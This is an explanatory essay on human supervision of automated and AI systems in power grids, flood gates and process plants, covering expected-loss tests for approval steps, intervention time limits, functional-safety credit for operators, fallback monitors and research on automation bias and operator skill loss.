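Suppose an operator must approve each decision the software makes. The software is wrong 1 percent of the time, each uncaught error costs €10 million, and the operator catches 60 percent of the errors, so approval prevents an average loss of €60,000 per decision. If the operator also vetoes 2 percent of correct decisions, at €1 million each, those vetoes cost an average of €19,800 per decision, and delay costs another €30,000. Approval then saves a net €10,200 per decision. If the operator catches only 40 percent of the errors, approval loses €9,800 per decision. The break-even point is just under 50 percent, so the choice depends on the share of errors operators actually catch, which only measurement can establish.

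Better software can also remove the reason for requiring approval. With the other numbers unchanged and *c* at 60 percent, approval is no longer worthwhile once the error rate falls below about 0.83 percent. A company that upgraded its software and cut errors from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would have reason to drop an approval step that still made sense for a competitor with the older version.

Telling operators to be more suspicious may not help, because suspicion tends to raise *v* along with *c*. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that a checker could detect every error by rejecting everything, if false alarms had no limit or cost. In the example, rejecting everything would save €100,000 per decision and cost €1,020,000.

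Some published versions of the test leave out wrongful vetoes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for when to check data that software has read from documents. In the notation used here, review pays when the software's chance of being right is less than 1 − *r* − *D*/*L*, where *r* is the chance that an error remains after review. With the first set of numbers, *r* is 0.4 percent and the threshold is 99.3 percent. The software is right 99 percent of the time, so review pays. The gain appears to be €30,000, but that figure leaves out the €19,800 cost of wrongful vetoes. According to the paper, a practical model may have to include errors introduced during review. Its conclusion that no single confidence threshold suits decisions with different losses, review costs and reviewers applies to grids as much as to invoices.

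An operator's time is limited, so a company may have to choose which decisions to send for approval. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that, when the number of reviews is capped, the lowest-cost policy is to send the cases with the largest expected savings first and stop when review is no longer expected to save anything. Review improves accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the software on those cases. An operator who is less accurate than the software on average may still be more accurate on the few cases where the software does poorly.

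The test gives clear answers for some of the four cases. If approving a switch takes longer than the cascade takes to spread, *D* includes the blackout, and no value of *c* can make approval worthwhile. For a traffic light, a bad timing might waste €30 of drivers' time. With the same 1 percent error rate and 60 percent catch rate, approval would save 18 cents on average, less than the operator earns in a minute.

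The flood gate is more surprising, because a wrongful veto there causes a flood. Suppose that 10 percent of the software's closures are needless, that each of these costs €5 million in delayed shipping, and that the operator catches 90 percent of them. Requiring the operator's approval then saves an average of €450,000 per decision. But if a flood costs €10 billion and the operator wrongly vetoes one necessary closure in 1,000, the ministry's figure, the expected loss is €9 million per decision. Needless closures can also do damage beyond delaying ships. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that closing London's barrier too often would make it less reliable, because staff could not maintain it to the required standard. Even if that made each needless closure ten times as costly, approval would save only €4.5 million per decision, half the expected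 loss from wrongful vetoes.

These invented figures support the Dutch choice only if the alternative is an operator who can refuse the software's decision but do nothing else. If the operator can also close a gate when the software fails to, that adds protection the formula does not count. London's duty controller makes the decision rather than approving one, so the calculation cannot show that the British choice is wrong.

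### What the test leaves out

A company rarely knows the probabilities well enough. If its software has made 300 decisions without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. In the grid example, approval is worthwhile at an error rate of 1 percent but not at 0.8 percent, so even this record would not show whether to require it.

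Organisations handle such ignorance differently, and this can determine the level of supervision they choose. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, uses 65 questions about risk to place a system at one of the directive's four levels. Officials who do not know an answer must select the option with the lowest score. On a question about risk, that makes the system look safer and can reduce the human involvement required. A grid company that assumed the worst about every unknown would tend to add supervision instead.

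Rare catastrophes also make the choice difficult, because an event that the company may never have seen can reverse the result. Suppose one error in 1,000 costs €10 billion and the rest still cost €10 million. The average loss from an error roughly doubles, to €20 million. Requiring approval now saves money even if the operator catches only 40 percent of errors, with a gain of about €30,000 instead of a loss. The calculation also assumes that the operator is as likely to catch the catastrophic error as any other, but a storm that confuses the software may confuse the operator too.

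An average also treats a 1 percent chance of losing €10 million as equal to a one-in-100,000 chance of losing €10 billion. A company could survive the smaller loss but not the larger, and people who live behind a flood gate may reasonably care more about the worst case than the average. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discussed criteria other than expected value. A company that uses one of those can choose a different level of supervision even with the same data.

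The formula also has no term for who bears each loss or who is accountable for it. A grid company that counted its own losses but not its customers' would use a smaller *L* and have less reason to require approval.

Putting a person in the process does not by itself make anyone accountable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) requires that a system's behaviour be traceable to someone who understood and could influence it. A manager who can neither understand nor change the system does not meet this requirement. Kandikatla and Radeljić also relay a warning about the "moral crumple zone", in which the people nearest to an opaque system take the blame for its failures.

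Accountability can still justify human approval that loses money on average. People ordered out of their homes can question a mayor and vote against one, which they cannot do with a forecasting model. But a mayor could be accountable either by giving the order on the night or by setting the level that triggers an evacuation a year earlier and defending it in public. The Dutch flood gate follows the second approach, since people chose the water level at which the software closes it.

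## Whether a person can intervene in time

An approval step or a stop button protects people only if the operator can use it before the damage occurs. For one danger and one operator, the condition is

*t*(alert) + *t*(notice) + *t*(diagnose) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) < time to harm

The system has to raise an alert. The operator then has to notice it, work out what is wrong, choose a response and carry it out. The last term on the left includes the time the equipment needs to respond, which was 25 minutes for the power station in the overload example. Time to harm runs from the first detectable sign of danger to the point after which nobody can prevent the damage.

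The time available to intervene begins at the first detectable sign of a problem, but the operator can only start responding at the alert. A company that sets its alarm to sound later to reduce false alarms leaves the operator less time to respond.

### Milliseconds, ten minutes, a day

Some electrical faults do their damage within 100 milliseconds. A person needs about a quarter of a second just to react to a light coming on, so no operator can intervene in time, even with a stop button. People can still supervise the equipment, but only beforehand, by setting and testing its limits, or afterwards, by studying what it did.

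A ten-minute fault is harder to judge. Suppose the alarm sounds after 30 seconds and the operator notices it 30 seconds later, then takes three minutes to diagnose the fault, one to decide what to do and two to act. That comes to seven minutes, with three to spare.

Safety engineers at refineries and chemical plants might well reject that margin. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs*, give the rules of thumb they use as consultants. The operator should finish within a "maximum allowable response time", usually no more than half the time available. That limit should be longer than five minutes if the operator can do everything from the control room, and longer than ten if someone has to go out into the plant. Half of ten minutes is exactly five, so the ten-minute fault narrowly fails, however quick the operator is. But the paper also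 describes the limit as the time from the alarm setting to the point of no return. An engineer using that description could allow the operator nearly the whole ten minutes, and the fault would pass.

With a day's warning, the operator can run a simulation, telephone a specialist or send a technician to look. A person may still be unable to intervene in time if the action itself is slow. If a river will flood a town in 24 hours and moving everyone out takes 18, officials have six hours for everything else. A day also covers two or three shifts, so each operator has to pass the problem on to the next.

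AI can sometimes give operators more time to intervene by warning them earlier. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a system for ships taking on compressed hydrogen as fuel. Hydrogen sensors show only the present concentration, and a detailed physical simulation of a leak takes hours, while the operator has minutes. The AI system estimates the leak rate from early readings, then forecasts within seconds how the gas will spread and how uncertain the forecast is. The operator may then be able to act before the gas becomes flammable and an automatic shutdown begins. Flehmig and colleagues tested the system on data from an experimental channel because they knew of no open dataset from the room inside a ship where leaked hydrogen would collect. The tests therefore don't show how many minutes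 the system would gain at a real dock.

An automatic shutdown leaves an operator less time to intervene. *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining trade magazine PTQ, describes the usual sequence, in which a disturbance passes the alarm setting, then the setting that triggers the shutdown, and only then becomes unsafe. An operator who hopes to avoid the shutdown has only the time between the alarm and the shutdown to act.

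### How much credit an operator's response earns

Functional safety is the engineering discipline that sets how reliable the equipment and actions that prevent accidents must be. Its standard for the process industries, such as oil and chemicals, is IEC 61511. Engineers often use it with layer-of-protection analysis, which multiplies the rate of a dangerous fault by the chance that each safeguard fails. A safeguard that fails one in every ten times it is needed reduces the risk tenfold.

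Safety assessments usually credit an operator who responds to an alarm with a tenfold reduction in risk. *Control systems*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives one failure in ten demands as typical for operator action and one in 100 as the best. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats the alarm as a "low integrity" function if the company claims no more than a tenfold reduction. For a larger claim, the company has to manage the sensor, the alarm, the operator and the equipment the operator uses as a safety instrumented system under IEC 61511. EEMUA's *Safety Related Alarm*, a definition from an association of industrial equipment users, requires the whole function, including the operator, to fail less than once in ten demands when the company makes such a claim.

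IEC 61511 separately limits the credit for a plant's ordinary control system to a risk-reduction factor of ten, according to a podcast from the engineering firm Kenexis, and many alarms reach the operator through that system. Giving an alarm its own sensors, panel and certified safety controller does not make the operator more reliable. The International Society of Automation (ISA, 2016) reported that many designers are uncomfortable with the argument that such an alarm deserves more credit, and it thought they had good reason.

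Suppose a dangerous fault occurs once in ten years, the rate that *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety* uses as an example. If the operator fails once in ten demands and an automatic shutdown fails once in 100, the accident rate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year

or one accident in 10,000 years. Changing one number at a time gives the following results.

| Change | Calculation | One accident in |
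|---|---|---|
| The operator fails once in 100 demands | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 100,000 years |
| The operator fails once in five demands | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.01 | 5,000 years |
| Nobody responds to the alarm | 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 | 1,000 years |
| The fault occurs every year | 1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 1,000 years |

The failure rate of one in five comes from *Use Alarm Management to Make Your Plant Safer*, a paper by the safety consultancy exida. According to the paper, the true rate may be higher, because the most important alarms tend to sound during major upsets. The last row matters most for a company replacing old software with AI. If the new software causes dangerous faults ten times as often, it cancels the operator's entire contribution to safety.

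Multiplying the numbers is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. If a faulty sensor causes all the shutdown's failures, and the alarm uses the same sensor, the operator will get no alarm whenever the shutdown fails. The accident rate then returns to one in 1,000 years. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Integrate people into process safety* (2026) explains that an operator's wrong or late response can also start an incident. Bridges and colleagues give operators no credit for catching their own mistakes, since the tiredness or distraction that caused the mistake may still be there. By the same reasoning, a grid company should give no credit to an alarm that comes from the software whose error created the danger.

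Bridges and colleagues allow the tenfold credit without further calculation only if the operator has at least 15 minutes, has explicit criteria and instructions, does not need other people for the emergency response, and can see whether the action worked. If 15 minutes is half the time available, the time to harm must be at least 30 minutes. The Petro Solutions document *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer* gives 10 to 15 minutes as the typical minimum for action from a control room. A careful company could therefore find published support for a minimum of 5, 10 or 15 minutes.

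The overload predicted for 2:40 leaves the operator enough time under any of these minimums. The case may still fail for lack of explicit criteria if the company has not set the probability at which the operator must act.

Operators also have to practise. Bridges (2017), in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, recommends enough practice to bring the chance of failure below one in ten, which may require one drill per operator per alarm per year. With 20 operators and 50 such alarms, that is 1,000 drills a year, so a company can count on operator response as a safeguard for only a limited number of alarms. Showing with 95 percent confidence that operators fail less than one time in ten takes 29 drills in a row without a failure. Showing that they fail less than one time in 100 takes about ten times as many.

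### What the operator can do to the system

An operator with enough time also needs a way to affect the system. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), usually called TS 8200, is a specification from two international standards bodies. Under this specification, an AI system is controllable if it can show its state to a controller, and accept and carry out instructions that change that state. The controller may be a person or another machine. In the overload case, an operator could intervene in five ways.

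The operator's quickest option is to *disregard* the software's proposal. This prevents the switch only if the software needs approval to act, and either way the operator has done nothing about the overload.

To *override* the software, the operator replaces its switch with a different one, and so must understand the problem well enough to choose a better one. This can require every term in the time condition, including a full diagnosis. The software also has to leave the operator's choice in place. If it recalculates every five minutes, it might otherwise restore its own.

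The operator can reverse a switch by closing the breaker again. But the flows on the grid at 2:30 differ from those at 2:10, so the old arrangement may no longer be safe. TS 8200 also warns that a change can have irreversible side effects on the surroundings.

A *stop* command halts the software partway through whatever it is doing. If the plan was to open one line and then close another, stopping between the two may be worse than finishing or never starting. TS 8200 includes the computing term "atomic operation", which means an operation that happens either completely or not at all. A designer could treat the two steps as one atomic operation, as far as the breakers allow, and let the operator stop the software only before the first or after the second.

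Finally, the operator can *move the system to a safe state*. TS 8200 defines this as a state that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control, and it counts any uncertain state as unsafe. A system can work as specified in an unsafe state or fail in a safe one, so a light showing that the software is running does not show that the grid is safe. Designers of AI based on deep learning can never be sure they have identified every state, which makes it hard to guarantee a way back to safety from all of them.

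None of these interventions works if the system cannot receive instructions. TS 8200 calls this an "out of control state" and gives interrupted communications as one possible cause. A storm that overloads a power line could also cut the communications link to the line's breakers.

Sometimes the operator has to take over completely. TS 8200 treats this transfer of control as a separate step, in which one controller releases the control points (the switches and functions used to command the system) and another takes them over. The new controller can act only after the transfer, so the transfer time must be added to the left side of the time condition. The specification says that the transfer should ideally happen within "reasonable" limits of time and complexity, which is too vague for an engineer to test a design against.

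### When switching off is dangerous

Some equipment is safe when switched off. The emergency shutdown at a hydrogen fuelling station for ships closes valves and stops pumps, and the ship can wait. But a power grid has to match supply and demand from moment to moment. Disconnecting a power station leaves the others to make up the difference, and disconnecting a line shifts its load onto neighbouring lines. If a company switches off the software that balances its grid, someone or something else must take over immediately.

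When air traffic software fails, the aircraft are still in the air, and controllers have to take over its work just as they lose the information it gave them. Driverless cars that stop in a power cut may block the road for everyone else, including the fire brigade.

In these settings a safe fallback usually has to keep the service running in a simpler form. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is the international guidance on building one, and its text appears unchanged in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). One design has a monitor that watches the AI and switches to a conventional controller when something looks wrong. Another limits the AI to a range of actions that a non-AI program has checked. In the overload case, that program could calculate the new power flows with ordinary equations and refuse any switch that would overload another line,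 regardless of the AI's confidence. A third design combines the answers of several independently trained models by a vote.

TR 5469 also describes how these designs can fail. A model may be confident when it is wrong, which gives a monitor little to detect. If the limits are too tight, the AI behaves like the limiter and the company gains nothing from having it. Physical systems also take time to respond, so the monitor has to switch to the backup while the system can still reach a safe state, though it can do this far faster than a person.

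*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement for cars, in which a simple monitor checks a complex AI component and triggers a move to a safe state. This is useful because engineers can verify the monitor and the safe-state mechanism even if they cannot verify the AI. They still have to show that the monitor detects the failures that matter.

A human supervisor is another possible safeguard, but TR 5469 cautions that a person may not reduce the risk enough and may add to it. In its example, an automated car is driving cautiously because there is black ice on the road, and the driver takes over because they don't know about the ice.

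The report also sorts uses of AI by how close they are to the safety function. At usage level A1, AI can make automated decisions inside a safety-related system. At level C, AI is outside the safety function but can affect that function indirectly, and at level D it is separated well enough to have no effect. For AI that engineers cannot develop or review with any known set of methods, the report offers no way to reduce the risk sufficiently at levels A to C. At level D, existing safety methods are enough. Companies therefore have a strong reason to keep AI out of the safety function and to claim level D.

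Flehmig and colleagues claim it for their hydrogen system because a conventional emergency shutdown works independently of the AI, but the claim is debatable. Their system is meant to help operators avoid emergency shutdowns, and TR 5469's example of level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. The AI and the shutdown also use the same sensors, so one faulty sensor could give both a wrong reading. Another engineer could reasonably assign the system to level C and ask for more evidence.

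No finished standard settles that disagreement. TR 5469 is guidance, and its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440 (*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*), is still in development. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as a set of requirements for AI inside safety functions and for non-AI functions that protect AI systems. Part 3 gives worked examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. In October 2026, Flehmig and colleagues still had only TR 5469, published in 2024, to follow.

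### When every machine asks at once

The time condition assumes that the operator is free when the alert arrives. The Petro Solutions requires this for any credit, so an operator who is busy unloading a tanker does not count. Someone who supervises hundreds of machines may be busy with other machines.

Suppose one operator supervises 600 pumping stations, and each station needs a human decision once every ten hours on average. That makes 60 decisions an hour. If each takes 30 seconds, the operator can make 120 an hour and is busy half the time. As long as the stations' problems are unrelated, the hourly total will stay between about 40 and 80 in roughly 99 hours out of 100, which the operator can handle.

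Then a storm hits the whole region, and all 600 stations send a request for help within the same hour. The operator still clears 120 an hour, so the backlog grows by 480. If the requests arrive evenly, 20 are already waiting after two and a half minutes, and a new one will wait ten minutes for an answer. From then on, the operator is too late for any new fault that causes damage within ten minutes, even if every decision is correct. A request that arrives at the end of the hour will wait four hours. If demand then returns to 60 an hour, clearing the backlog will take a full eight-hour shift.

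Even this assumes that the operator keeps up the normal pace. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that constant alerts can overload operators, delay their responses and lead them to misinterpret information.

The storm also undermines the layer-of-protection calculation. An operator who fails on one in ten demands on an ordinary day will fail on most of the urgent requests during the storm, so the "nobody responds" row of the table becomes the realistic one. A company that tested its operators with one alarm at a time would not discover this problem.

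Five operators could just keep up with 600 requests an hour, and six would have a little time to spare. On an ordinary day, though, each of the six would have about five minutes of work an hour, and few companies would pay for that. Companies could call in extra staff when a storm is forecast, but a cyberattack or a faulty software update may come without warning.

The company can also reduce the number of decisions. If only 100 of the 600 requests are urgent and the software puts them first, one operator can answer them all within the hour, though the last few may wait most of that time. The ranking then affects safety, because a station in danger that the software places 400th will get no help for more than three hours. If all the stations have the same problem, the operator could give them a single answer in 30 seconds, but a mistake would then affect all 600. Each station also needs a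 safe default while it waits, such as continuing to pump at a fixed rate, which engineers have to choose and test before the storm.

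## How well people supervise automated systems

The time condition includes time for diagnosis, which an engineer might estimate at three minutes. Whether that estimate is right depends on what the operator has been doing for the past hour and for the past five years, both of which automation changes.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of this problem. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about chemical plants and similar processes. She argued that designers who see the operator as unreliable automate everything they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the automation and take over when it fails. These are the hardest parts of the work, and operators used to practise for them by doing the easier parts that are now automated.

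### What the operator loses

An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new temperature with a few well-timed adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes the temperature swing. This skill fades without use, so someone who ran a plant by hand for ten years and then watched a computer run it for another ten may control it like a novice when they take over. Something is usually wrong with the plant by then too, so if the temperature swings, the operator can't easily tell whether the cause is the fault or their own clumsy control.

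Operators' knowledge also fades. People recall most easily what they use often, and Bainbridge argued that they develop knowledge of a process only by using it and seeing the result. A grid operator who once worked out switching plans by hand and now picks them from a menu gets little of this practice or feedback. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later recruits would never acquire. If so, a company could automate, see no harm for a decade, and discover the problem when the last of those operators retired.

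*Situation awareness* means knowing what state a system is in, what that implies and what the system will probably do next. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. They built up predictions and decisions more than raw readings, so a glance at a screen could not replace that preparation. An operator who has to take over within two minutes must act without it. Researchers call this lack of awareness the out-of-the-loop problem.

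Attention also limits how well people supervise. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. She concluded that people cannot do the basic job of monitoring for rare faults and that an alarm has to do it, which leaves open who would notice a broken alarm. Making operators keep a log helps little, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

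Good automation can also hide a fault. If a controller keeps opening a valve to make up for a slow leak, the pressure stays steady and the operator sees nothing odd until the valve is fully open and can no longer make up for the leak. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

*Ironies of Automation* is a short review based on other people's experiments and some observation of industrial plants, and a few of its claims go beyond its evidence. But its list of problems is still relevant. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) still count long periods of passive monitoring among the main obstacles to supervising AI.

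### Why people accept wrong advice

Automation bias can lead an operator to miss a danger because the software raised no alarm, or to follow the software's advice when it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of both errors in aviation and monitoring tasks that used older automation, and of automation bias in medical diagnosis and other decisions made with AI. People may overlook signs of an error or assume that the machine knows better than they do.

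The report also describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they already thought well of AI. Annotation is very different from grid control, but if an approval screen lets operators accept a proposed switching action with one click and requires a typed justification to reject it, they will probably reject too few.

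The habit is also partly reasonable. If the software is right 99 times in 100, an operator who accepts everything will be right just as often. An operator who catches 60 percent of errors but wrongly vetoes 2 percent of correct proposals will be right only about 97.6 percent of the time. Checking may still pass the expected-loss test, but the operator will conclude from most days at work that it is wasted effort.

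The strength of automation bias depends on who is supervising. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared samples from the US Military Academy at West Point and the general public. People first made an identification, then saw AI advice that contradicted it. Switching to a wrong answer counted as automation bias. The rates in the two samples were 9.0 and 3.9 percent, so a figure measured on one group could be badly wrong for another. As the paper acknowledges, the test covered only wrong advice, so it could not show how often people miss something because the AI failed to mention it.

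### Alarm floods

A control room can be quiet for a week and then receive hundreds of alarms in ten minutes. When a pump fails, the flow drops, then the pressure, then the level in a tank downstream, and each sets off an alarm when it crosses its limit. All of these alarms are correct, so more accurate alarms would not help. The operator has to find the single cause behind them while more alarms keep arriving.

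Two operators faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in July 1994, according to Britain's Health and Safety Executive. That is an average of one every 2.4 seconds, barely enough time to read an alarm, let alone work out what it means.

Bainbridge had warned a decade earlier that "a proliferation of flashing red lights will confuse rather than help", and recommended some form of automatic alarm analysis. Software now does this by grouping alarms by probable cause. Operators then rely on the software's diagnosis in an emergency. If the diagnosis is wrong or the software fails, they have to read the raw list of alarms, with little recent practice at doing so. Bainbridge saw the same danger in computer-generated displays, which operators come to depend on and may lose in an emergency.

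### What happens when the automation fails

In an experiment on the out-of-the-loop problem, published in 1995, people did a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning. The experimenters then made the system fail. Slower decisions after the failure were associated with low situation awareness, and how much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept.

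Single experiments of this kind are usually small. For example, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports one with 30 participants. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) describe a 2014 meta-analysis that three of them co-wrote. It combined 18 experiments comparing different degrees of automation (DOA). The 2014 team called the pattern they found the lumberjack effect, because the higher the trees are, the harder they fall.

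For each experiment, the researchers ranked the versions of the system from least to most automated and checked whether performance followed the same order. A score of 1 means exactly the same order and −1 the reverse. While the automation worked, performance improved with more of it (average score 0.51 across 16 experiments). After a breakdown, when people had to do the task by hand, those who had been using more automation tended to do worse (−0.34 across nine experiments). Situation awareness also declined with more automation (−0.29 across 11 experiments). Because these scores compare only rankings, they don't measure how many seconds or errors the extra automation added.

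The damage seemed greatest when automation went beyond analysing the situation and began to choose the action. In the running case, this is the difference between software that only forecasts the overload and software that also proposes the switch. Six of the experiments compared these two kinds of system. Their average score after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, so it would be unwise to base a rule on this figure.

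### The dispute over professionals

The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning looked at the other four and found little sign of the lumberjack effect.

| Who took part | Effect of more automation while it worked | Effect after a breakdown | Effect on situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
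| Air traffic controllers in a medium-fidelity simulator | None found | None found | None found |
| Airline pilots in a full simulator | Better performance | Not measured | Not measured |
| Active-duty military personnel on a futuristic drone task | None found | Not measured | None found |
| Military personnel on a drone task outside their expertise | Worse performance | Not measured | None found |

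Only the controllers had to cope with a breakdown, and the extra automation did them no measurable harm. A single experiment can easily miss a real effect, but this experiment was the only one of the 18 that tested the central claim on people doing their own job.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports a test with licensed nuclear crews in a full-scale power plant simulator. The crews worked through realistic procedures, either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. Their situation awareness rose with more automation, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it falls. The predicted effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

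In their reply, Wickens and colleagues pointed out that the automation in this experiment never failed. A valve in the plant's pressure relief system failed to close, while the software that helped crews follow their procedures kept working. They also objected that the awareness test covered which readings were important but not what they were, that each condition had only eight crews, and that the crews themselves did report more out-of-the-loop trouble at higher degrees of automation.

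The objection about the valve seems right, so the nuclear study cannot refute the lumberjack effect. When the plant fails but the software is sound, more automation may well help the operator. The lumberjack effect concerns cases where the software itself is wrong, and almost all the evidence on those still comes from students. Wickens and colleagues accept that the effect's relevance to real control rooms is still an open question.

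### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger test, though again with students. After about an hour of training, 204 undergraduates directed simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions. For half of them, the software highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether any would come too close. For the other half, the software resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. Both versions missed the same six of the 30 conflicts.

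The students whose software only highlighted aircraft were faster to resolve the conflicts it missed. This result, from 102 people in each group, supports the idea that people recover more slowly once the software chooses the action. But the software missed one conflict in five, and a real control centre would soon stop using software that unreliable. The students therefore had good reason to keep watching. Operators whose software fails once a year have much less reason to, so the experiment may understate the problem.

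*Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (Borghini, Latrach and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 20 professional air traffic controllers, with usable data from 17. The controllers handled heavy simulated traffic for eight minutes with advanced automation, eight with their ordinary tools, and eight with advanced automation that malfunctioned. During the malfunction, the software marked some conflicts as under control when it had done nothing about them. The researchers estimated each controller's workload, attention, stress, vigilance and effort from recordings of brain activity. These five measures were more closely linked to one another when controllers performed best.

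A control centre might one day use such signals to spot an operator in difficulty. The study is less helpful on whether controllers can catch bad automation. Its performance score is an expert observer's rating divided by the controller's own rating, adjusted for how quickly the controller answered a pop-up question. If two controllers answered equally fast, one whose ratings were both 2 out of 5 would score the same as one whose ratings were both 5. The malfunction always came last, after the controllers had been working for 16 minutes. The ethics approval has a 2017 number, so the experiment may be several years older than the paper.

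There is even less evidence for power grids. In April 2025, Leyli-abadi and colleagues described AI decision support in grid control rooms as "still in its infancy" and treated its effect on operators' thinking as a question to investigate.

Even the professionals in these experiments were in simulators and knew that researchers were watching them. A session of an hour or two also cannot show skills fading over years. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) offers recommendations for experiments in which people use an algorithm repeatedly, which is closer to how operators work.

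### When the software is better than its supervisor

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, covered 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone, by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks.

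These results are out of date because the AI in them dates from 2023 or earlier. If software has improved faster than its supervisors since then, people now worsen performance in more tasks. Average performance can mislead in safety work, though, because a supervisor could lower it slightly while preventing the only disaster.

Bainbridge wrote that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". She pointed out that if a company uses a computer because human judgement is not good enough, it is unclear whose decision should stand when the person and the computer disagree.

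*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies and found that they relied on people to do things that the evidence suggests people mostly cannot do, such as judging the quality of an algorithm's advice and overriding its mistakes. Green argues that requiring oversight can be worse than useless, because it makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt and shifts blame from the officials and vendors who chose the system to the front-line worker who failed to correct it. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that people can oversee it before relying on them to do so.

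Green was writing about government decisions, where an official may have no quick way to find out whether the algorithm is right. Infrastructure operators can sometimes check the software within a minute by reading a pressure gauge or calling a crew on site. Green's argument applies almost fully when no such check exists, as with a forecast of an overload 40 minutes away. A company that defends its software on the grounds that an operator approves each action should be able to say how often operators catch the software's errors.

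### Conditions for effective supervision

Sterz and colleagues proposed in 2024 that supervision is effective if and only if the supervisor meets four requirements, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) summarises. The supervisor needs *causal power*, which is the ability to change what the system does or its effects, and *epistemic access*, which is enough understanding of the system and the situation. The supervisor also needs *self-control*, which an exhausted operator at the end of a night shift may lack, and *fitting intentions*, which means wanting to fulfil the purpose of the role.

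Companies tend to give operators a stop button and a screen, which at best let them intervene and see what the system is doing. Motivation is harder to provide. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. Those operators had plenty of control over the process and were probably keeping up their skills, but they were not doing the job the company had designed for them.

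Gaube and colleagues turn the requirements into questions a company could ask about a particular control room. For monitoring, they ask whether the right information reaches the operator, whether the operator can notice it among everything else, and whether the operator will interpret it correctly. For intervention, they ask whether the operator is able to act, which includes having the authority and the willingness, and whether a workable action exists. In the overload case, the operator might have the right information but be unwilling to intervene, if past operators had to explain themselves when they rejected the software's plan but not when they accepted it.

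They also give three meanings of "effective", each more demanding than the last. *Handover* means that a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. *Error detection* means that a person recognises bad outputs and decides whether to override them. *Synergy* means that a person relies on the system when it is right and intervenes when it is wrong, well enough that the two together outperform either alone. The lumberjack experiments mostly concern handover, and the work on automation bias concerns error detection. The 2024 meta-analysis tested synergy, so its discouraging result does not show whether an operator can take over competently when the software stops.

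The template from Gaube and colleagues partly answers Green. A company might use it to find out in advance that its operators cannot do what a policy requires, but not to confirm that they can. Gaube and colleagues tried it on four cases, including air traffic control. In a hiring system, it showed that two people who shared the oversight might each leave it to the other. However, they define effectiveness as reducing the likelihood and severity of harm, which filling in a template does not measure. They also accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible where many AI systems interact.

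Some processes fail too fast for a person to step in. Bainbridge argued that such a process should not be built if a reliable automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

### Displays, training and workload

Designers turn most readily to better displays, but the measured benefits are uneven. The 2014 meta-analysis found no sign that clearer displays of what the automation was doing reduced the harm from breakdowns, though it had too few experiments to rule the effect out. Explanations have also disappointed. When 21 air traffic controllers, 11 of them students, used a conflict-resolution algorithm with three levels of explanation, the extra explanation was not always necessary. Gaube and colleagues cite a series of studies in which explanations did not guarantee that people understood a system or intervened reliably. Bainbridge suspected that a display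 can even be too easy to read, because operators who take in information without effort may learn less about the process behind it.

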